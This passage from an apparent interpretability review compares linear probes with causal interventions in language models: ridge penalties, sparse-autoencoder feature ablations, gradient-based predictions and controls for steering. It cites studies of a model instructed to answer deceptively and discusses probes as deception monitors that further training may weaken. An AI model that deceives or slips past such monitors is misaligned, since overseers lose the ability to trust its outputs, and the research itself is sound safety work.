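where c is the component's covariance with the target, v is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ is 0. Ridge regression uses a positive λ.

Suppose a probe is fit without a penalty on 8,000 examples, and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so it gets a weight of 0.25. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the target. Sampling noise typically gives it a correlation of about 0.011, and dividing by its standard deviation turns this into a weight of 1.1, more than four times that of the useful component. The useless component barely affects the probe's predictions, because its activations hardly vary, but it dominates the probe's direction.

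With a penalty of 10,000, λ/n is 1.25. The useful component's weight falls only to 0.19, while the useless one's falls to about 0.0001.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts about people born in the twentieth century. In one person's activations, they replaced the component along the probe's direction with the same component from a second person's activations. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. For comparison, they trained another direction so that swaps along it would shift the prediction this way.

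| Direction | Error when reading the year | Error after the swap | Angle from the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The errors in the two columns are on different scales. The swap error is also 13.7 with no intervention, so the unpenalised probe's direction had no useful effect.

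These reading errors were measured on the examples used to fit the probes. On held-out examples, the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe, so ordinary validation would have revealed a problem. Validation would have missed the problem on a small transformer that the researchers also tested. The unpenalised probe's held-out error there was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but steering with it still had virtually no effect.

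Regularisation only partly solves the problem. The ridge probe only halved the swap error, and too strong a penalty made interventions less effective. The researchers chose the penalty by its intervention results and reported those results on the same data, which makes the ridge probe look slightly better than it is. Their theory also covers only probes that predict numbers, while most probes in this field are logistic classifiers. Jayabahu's logistic probes had a penalty, but the one that classified truth more accurately was still less effective for interventions.

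The refit with the highest score is therefore not necessarily the best one to intervene with. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction that best separated the two classes scored 0.156 on the study's steering measure, while the average of the directions from several narrower probes scored 0.530.

The best layer for reading may not be clear from probe scores either. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening along its direction had the largest effect at layer 5. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention effect. A researcher who chooses the penalty or the layer this way needs fresh prompts to measure the final effect.

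### Which features in a probe's direction affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe's direction into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands of learned directions. The model was Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively.

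The researchers ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

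| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that best match the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's actual score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best matched the probe's direction moved its score more than the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. A large weight in a probe is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on that feature. But the comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly by their effect on the same output. When they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, using sets of 28, the gap narrowed: the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the best-matching features changed 8.5%.

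The paper's title also overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. The most effective set of features came from reconstructing the probe's score, without using the model's output. Judging features by their alignment with the probe, without considering how active they were, did not work.

Tiwari and colleagues also point out that 86 of the 90 changed answers in one test went from "True" to "False", which they take as a sign that the features control the answer. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few "False" answers to change. It changed 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" ones. This difference could reflect a general push towards "False", the same ambiguity as in the secret-bit game.

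### Why a probe mispredicts an intervention

A probe's weights can fail to predict what an intervention will do, even if the model's output rises by 1 whenever the activation the probe reads rises by 1. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why, using activations H = (X, X). As in the earlier (y, y) example, both activations have the same value. The probe reads the first, but the model's output is the second. Based on the probe's weights, adding 1 to the first activation should raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change.

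Their theorem covers any small edit to the activations. Let ρ be the average change that a linear probe predicts and α the average change that the model's own gradients predict. A gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. Then

ρ − α = s + c − e

Only the term c is nonzero in the (X, X) example. It arises when the intervention changes different activations from the ones that normally vary together.

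The term s compares the slope across prompts with the slope around each prompt. Suppose an activation is either −1 or 1, and the output is 0 at −1 and 1 at 1, but flat near both activation values. A line through the two points has a slope of 0.5, so the probe predicts that a small push to the activation will change the output, when in fact it has no effect.

The term e matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in an ablation. Removing a feature changes the activations most on prompts where the feature is most active. If the model is also unusually sensitive to the feature on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer.

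Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The probes predicted the model's output from the activity of single features. For a typical feature, the effect predicted by the gradients was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect predicted by the probe. When the researchers ablated single features, the gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the probes in 17% to 35%. The probes scored low partly because they read only the last token. Many of the features were active only at earlier tokens, so the probes predicted no change for them, which the researchers counted as wrong.

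Gradients can't replace the intervention either, because they describe only the effects of small changes. When the researchers pushed a feature to five times its highest observed activity, the response per unit usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than 50%.

### Evidence that would support a claim of use

Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention whose result could prove the researcher's prediction wrong. Before testing, the researcher should fix the direction, its sign and the layer, and state how the behaviour should change. Jayabahu counted a response as steering only if it grew steadily with the size of the push, followed the correct sign for each trial, and differed from the effect of applying the same push on every trial.

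Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this standard in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and fitted a probe on activations from prompts that asked for "Yes" or "No". Adding the probe's direction at an intermediate layer shifted the models towards "correct" in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. It had the same effect in all 14 when A meant correct and B meant incorrect, and in 13 when the letters were swapped. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect.

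Reversing the letters helps separate the effect of meaning from a preference for A, which would increase the shift towards "correct" when A meant correct and reduce it when B did. The shift was 1.30 per unit of steering in the first version and 0.46 in the second. If the two effects add up, the meaning contributed about 0.88, and the preference for A added about 0.42 in the first version and subtracted the same amount in the second. The result doesn't rule out a general tendency to approve answers, or show that the models use this direction without steering. Swapping in values from other prompts, as Emneby and colleagues did, would keep the changes along that direction within their natural range.

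Random directions need to change the activations by a comparable amount. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers damaged models so that they produced language like that of people with aphasia, then tried to undo the damage by steering. Steering along the damage's own direction worked in 95% of cases, but steering the same distance in random directions worked in 91%, so the 95% is not strong evidence that the direction mattered. Tiwari and colleagues used a weaker control, random features that matched the other sets only in number. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 random ones probably changed very little.

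The model's output must also remain intact. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass. Accuracy on all trials is a better check. At an early checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, steering towards the probe's answers fixed some errors but spoiled more correct answers than it fixed, lowering overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%.

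A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports that steering along linear directions had a steady but insufficient effect even at a site where other interventions had already confirmed a causal role. A weak steering effect therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't use the information. Ablation can't show this either unless it actually removes the information.

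### When reading the property is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. A developer who wants to monitor a model for deception, for example, only needs a probe that detects it reliably. A successful refit shows that such a probe is possible in the tested condition, provided the probe detects deception itself and not something that accompanies it.

Jang and colleagues pursue this goal in the rest of their study. When they changed the question from whether an answer was correct to whether it was incorrect, the frozen probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650, and the models' own verdicts scored 0.665. A refitted probe reached 0.805. The researchers then removed from the frozen probe the few directions along which activations changed with the instructions, which raised its AUROC to 0.802 without any labels from the new condition. The edited probe separated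 correct from incorrect answers better than the models' verdicts did, which is useful for a monitor even if the models never use the probe's direction.

Whether a model uses the information can still affect how long a monitor keeps working. Further training can remove information the model doesn't need without making its output worse. Similarly, ordinary training quickly removed most of the decodability that Dingeto's extra classifiers had added.
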